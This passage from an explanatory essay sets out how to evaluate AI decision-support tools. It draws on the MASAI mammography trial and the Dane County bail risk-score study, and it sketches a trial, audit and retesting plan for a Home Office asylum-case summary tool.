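Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not measure the time saved. They estimated it by assuming 50 readings an hour, which gave a saving of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women. If radiologists in the AI group took 20% longer over each reading, perhaps because nobody would check their work, the 44% fewer readings would save only 33% of the time.

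Finding more cancers isn't always good either, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating them can't help but cause some. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found between screenings or within two years of the last one. The researchers had to follow every woman for at least two years to count them.

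Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is just below the margin of 1.2, or 20% more interval cancers, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless says that AI "achieved a 12% reduction".

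Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin after considering both workload and interval cancers, and any such margin implies how many extra cancers would be acceptable in exchange for the time saved. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase means about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. AI-supported screening saves about 91,000 readings per 100,000 women, or 1,800 hours at 50 readings an hour. If interval cancers rose by the full 20%, a health service would gain about 50 hours of radiologists' time for each extra cancer. The best estimate was a fall in interval cancers, so nobody had to accept that trade-off.

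Screening found 76 extra cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. If the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Chance affects both numbers, but the gap suggests that many of the extra cancers were either caught more than two years early, which is valuable, or would never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade *in situ* cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, which supports the first explanation. The next round of screening should help settle the question, because cancers caught early in this round can't turn up in that one. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to study it.

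It is also unknown how well the result applies elsewhere. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The published results don't include deaths or cost-effectiveness. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* predicts that replacing both human readers with AI would be the most cost-effective option in Britain, but this prediction comes from a model, and in MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram.

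A much larger British trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million over three years, or about £14 per woman invited.

### Auditing finished work and planting errors

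Pathologists can confirm a cancer under a microscope, but asylum decisions have no such test. The nearest substitute is a blind audit of finished work from both groups. The audit gives the excess error rate δ, and therefore the break-even error cost λ\*.

The main drawback of this audit is the expert time it requires. At two hours per decision, auditing 1,060 decisions in each group would take about 4,200 hours, more than two years of one person's work. Blinding is also hard to maintain, because AI-assisted writing often has a recognisable style. An evaluator can test the blinding by asking assessors to guess which decisions involved AI and checking whether they do better than chance. Assessors should read the transcript and list the important facts before they see the decision. If they start with a well-written decision, they may miss the same fact the caseworker missed.

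Evaluators can use *planted errors* to test how hard people look for mistakes, which an audit of the errors that got through can't easily show. The evaluator takes an accurate summary, removes or changes an important fact, and sees whether the person notices. Buçinca and colleagues used this method in an experiment on judging the fat content of meals. Their simulated AI was wrong on six of 24 questions. The errors always came at the same positions, although the meals at those positions varied, so everyone met them after the same amount of practice.

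To test an asylum tool, 100 caseworkers could each decide a closed case whose summary leaves out an arrest. If 60 of them find the arrest in the transcript, the true share of caseworkers who would find it is probably between 50% and 70%. Another 100 should decide the same cases without a summary, because people also miss things when they read unaided. If 90 of them find the arrest, the faulty summary has led 30 more caseworkers in every 100 to miss it.

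Testing on closed cases protects claimants, but caseworkers may read less carefully if they know their decisions won't affect anyone, or more carefully if they know they are being tested. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so evaluators should copy them from mistakes the tool has made. They should plant few, because a caseworker who finds an error in every third summary will soon stop trusting any of them.

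### Silent running and staggered rollout

In *silent running*, the tool processes real cases before launch, but the people deciding them never see its output. Specialists compare the output with the source. This shows how often the tool fails on the office's own cases, including the long and confused ones that a demonstration would leave out, and it can't harm claimants. If 9% of 400 summaries failed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 12%. The office pays for the checks and saves no time. Silent running can rule out a bad tool, but it can't show that a good one helps, because it doesn't test how staff would respond to the output.

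The MASAI team is doing something similar retrospectively. Lång told AuntMinnie that they are running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. They can then compare how radiologists with and without AI handled mammograms with similar scores.

A *staggered rollout* gives the tool to every office eventually, but in random order. Offices still waiting for the tool serve as the comparison group for those already using it. This design suits outcomes that a short trial can't capture, such as appeals, complaints and patients' later health. It can also show whether faster decisions lengthen the next queue, as long as each office sends its cases to its own appeal court or clinic. Managers often accept it because every office gets the tool and most rollouts happen in stages anyway. The Home Office's search tool reached all its units over several months. If the department had randomised the order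 and tracked appeals, it could have learned much more at little extra cost.

Offices are few, though, and they differ. If only eight take part and two start each quarter, a staffing crisis in one office could distort the result. Later months also contain more assisted decisions, so evaluators have to separate the tool's effect from other changes during the rollout. They should sort appeals by the date of the original decision, because an appeal lodged after the tool arrived may concern a decision made before it.

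### When outcomes are visible for only some decisions

Some decisions make it hard to tell afterward whether they were mistaken. A judge who releases a defendant before trial may later learn that the person was arrested again, but a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble.

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied this problem in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release a defendant on a signed promise or require cash bail. In randomly selected cases only, the judge saw a risk score based on the defendant's age and criminal history.

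Their method works because the two groups of defendants are alike. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, and for simplicity the judge either releases or detains them:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and arrested again | 140 | 150 |
| Released and not arrested again | 560 | 590 |
| Detained | 300 | 260 |

Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without the score, judges released 560 of these people and so wrongly detained *N* − 560. With the score they wrongly detained *N* − 590. The difference is

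$$(N - 590) - (N - 560) = -30$$

whatever *N* is. The score led to 30 fewer wrongful detentions and ten more wrongful releases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. Someone who considers a wrongful release more than three times as bad as a wrongful detention should reject the score.

The method can show how the number of people judges wrongly detained changed, but not how many there were. It also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change how a judge handles the rest. In Dane County, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions. Following the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judges.

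The same arithmetic would work for asylum if every refused claimant appealed and the tribunal's rulings were always right, but about a third don't appeal and many appeals end without a ruling. The comparison would also mislead if the tool changed who appeals, for instance by producing refusal letters that look harder to challenge. Appeals can therefore supplement an audit but can't replace it.

### Why agreement, trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes

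All these designs cost more than a survey, so evaluators often ask staff whether they trust the tool or count how often staff agree with it, but neither method measures whether the decisions are good.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same rate of agreement with an AI can produce very different results. In its example, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven, so agreement is 70%. If the person follows it in the seven cases where it is right and overrides it in the other three, all ten decisions are correct. If they follow it in the three cases where it is wrong and in only four of the others, four decisions are correct.

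High agreement may also mean that the tool changed nothing, because the person would have made the same decision alone. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely. In the study of MRI scans, clinicians tended to stick to their first opinions, which limited any benefit.

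Users' trust can be a misleading measure of how well an AI supports their judgment. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants judged from photographs of meals whether the fat content was above a given percentage. The simulated AI explained its recommendations either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing similar meals. Participants trusted and preferred the lists, but they were better at spotting the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. An office that chose between the two by surveying users would have picked the version with which they caught fewer errors.

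Buçinca and colleagues also tried an easier test, used by other researchers, in which participants predict what the AI will decide. In that test, people preferred the similar meals. An evaluator can therefore get the wrong answer by using an easier task as well as by asking about feelings. The participants were online workers judging photographs, and professionals might choose more wisely, but satisfaction was also a poor guide among the physicians who used Prof. Valmed.

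Better measures record what people do. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) recommends logging how often people accept wrong advice and how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one. Lee notes that people may say they distrust a tool and still follow it when short of time. To count changed answers, an evaluator has to record each person's first answer before they see the AI's. This step is itself a form of cognitive forcing and may alter the result. Recording first answers in only a random tenth of cases would limit this effect.

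These measures suit tools that recommend a decision, but a summary makes no recommendation, so users' agreement with it can't be measured. Sivaraman and colleagues criticise evaluations that treat every tool as if it made the same decision as its user. For a summary tool, the useful measure is how often facts left out of the summary are also missing from the caseworker's reasons.

### A plan for a caseworker summary tool

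Suppose the Home Office wanted to test its summary tool again. It could begin with 400 summaries in silent running, and fix the tool first if anything like the 22% that failed in live use failed again. The planted-error test on closed cases could run at the same time. The main trial might then look like this:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Groups | 150 caseworkers, with each of their cases assigned at random to have a summary or not |
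| Sample | 3,000 decisions in each group |
| Time | All staff minutes from transcript to finished decision, including specialists' checks and corrections |
| Quality | Blind audit of every decision against the transcript before the letter goes out |
| Margins | Fewer than 2 extra flawed decisions and fewer than 1.5 extra wrongful refusals per 100 |
| Stopping rule | Pause if, after 1,000 audits per group, flawed decisions are at least 2.5 percentage points more common with the tool |
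| Follow-up | Appeals for at least two years |

The sample size is based on the assumption that 7% of decisions are flawed and 4% are wrongful refusals, with or without the tool. The 7% matches the share that the department's own assessors rated both unsatisfactory and wrong, and the 4% is a guess that the first few hundred audits could correct. With 3,000 decisions per group, a harmless tool has about an 85% chance of meeting each margin and at least a 70% chance of meeting both. The margins here only illustrate the arithmetic, and the panel should set the real ones.

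Caseworkers should get the summaries as they would in normal use. Specialists should filter the summaries only if they would normally do so, and the trial should count their time. The audit protects claimants because assessors can send a flawed decision back before it takes effect. A third group could receive summaries with references to the transcript, which would directly test Lijo's prediction about output that is easier to check.

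A harmless tool would trigger the stopping rule less than 2% of the time, while one that raised the rate of flawed decisions from 7% to 11% would trigger it almost 90% of the time. MASAI had a comparable safeguard. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers checked that AI-supported screening was finding more than three cancers per 1,000, and could have halted the trial if it wasn't. The asylum trial shouldn't stop early for good results, because the first 1,000 cases are too few to rule out the harms that the margins describe.

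If each made one decision per working day, 150 caseworkers would finish in about eight weeks, no longer than one phase of the original pilot. Most of the extra work would be the audits, which would take 12,000 hours at two hours each. But if the tool saves 23 minutes on each of 96,000 decisions a year, as claimed, it saves 36,800 hours a year and would make up the audit time in about four months.

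Appeals within the trial would reveal only the flaws that assessors missed, since the others would already have been corrected. To measure the effect on appeals as a whole, the department could give the tool to its remaining units in random order. It should also keep a few caseworkers off the tool entirely, in case using summaries changes how the others read transcripts that come without a summary.

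### What if the model changes before the trial ends?

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. By then the AI company had released newer software. Language models change even faster, so a department that waits five years for trial results will get results for a product it can no longer buy.

Much of the delay came from waiting for outcomes rather than running the trial. An eight-week trial with a blind audit can produce results within months. Updating the AI partway through doesn't invalidate the comparison, as long as both groups run at the same time. The result is an average over the versions in use, which may be more relevant than a result for a single version to an office that will keep updating.

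After the trial, the office can retest each new version on stored cases. Lång and colleagues kept MASAI's mammograms for this purpose. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* shows why an update needs its own test. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. But it did no better on interval cancers, which screening had missed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

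For a summary tool, the archive could be 400 transcripts with an agreed list of the important facts in each. The office should look at which summaries changed as well as the overall score. If an update fixes 20 summaries and breaks 14, the overall score improves, but the 14 may all omit the same kind of threat. The developer shouldn't see the archive, or the tool may end up tuned to those 400 transcripts.

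Testing a new version on stored cases can't show how people will respond to it, and better software may not improve decisions if staff check it less. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could encourage over-reliance. The way people use the software can also change without an update. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard screening among MASAI's first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better.

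A continuous audit can detect such changes. Suppose an office audits 50 randomly chosen decisions a week and normally finds 7% flawed, or 28 in eight weeks. If it investigates whenever it finds 39 or more in eight weeks, chance alone will cause a false alarm in roughly one eight-week period out of 40. If the share of flawed decisions rose to 12%, the office would investigate about 93% of the time. If it also handles a random 5% of cases without AI and audits enough of them, it can tell whether the tool or something else, such as a new kind of claim, caused the rise. The office could also repeat the planted-error test twice a year, since people's attention may slip even if the software doesn't change.

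If a tool's role changes, its earlier evaluation is no longer enough. Sivaraman and colleagues caution that results from one role may not hold in another. An update that makes summaries more accurate needs a retest and continued audits, but an update that has the tool recommend whether to grant or refuse asylum needs a new trial.
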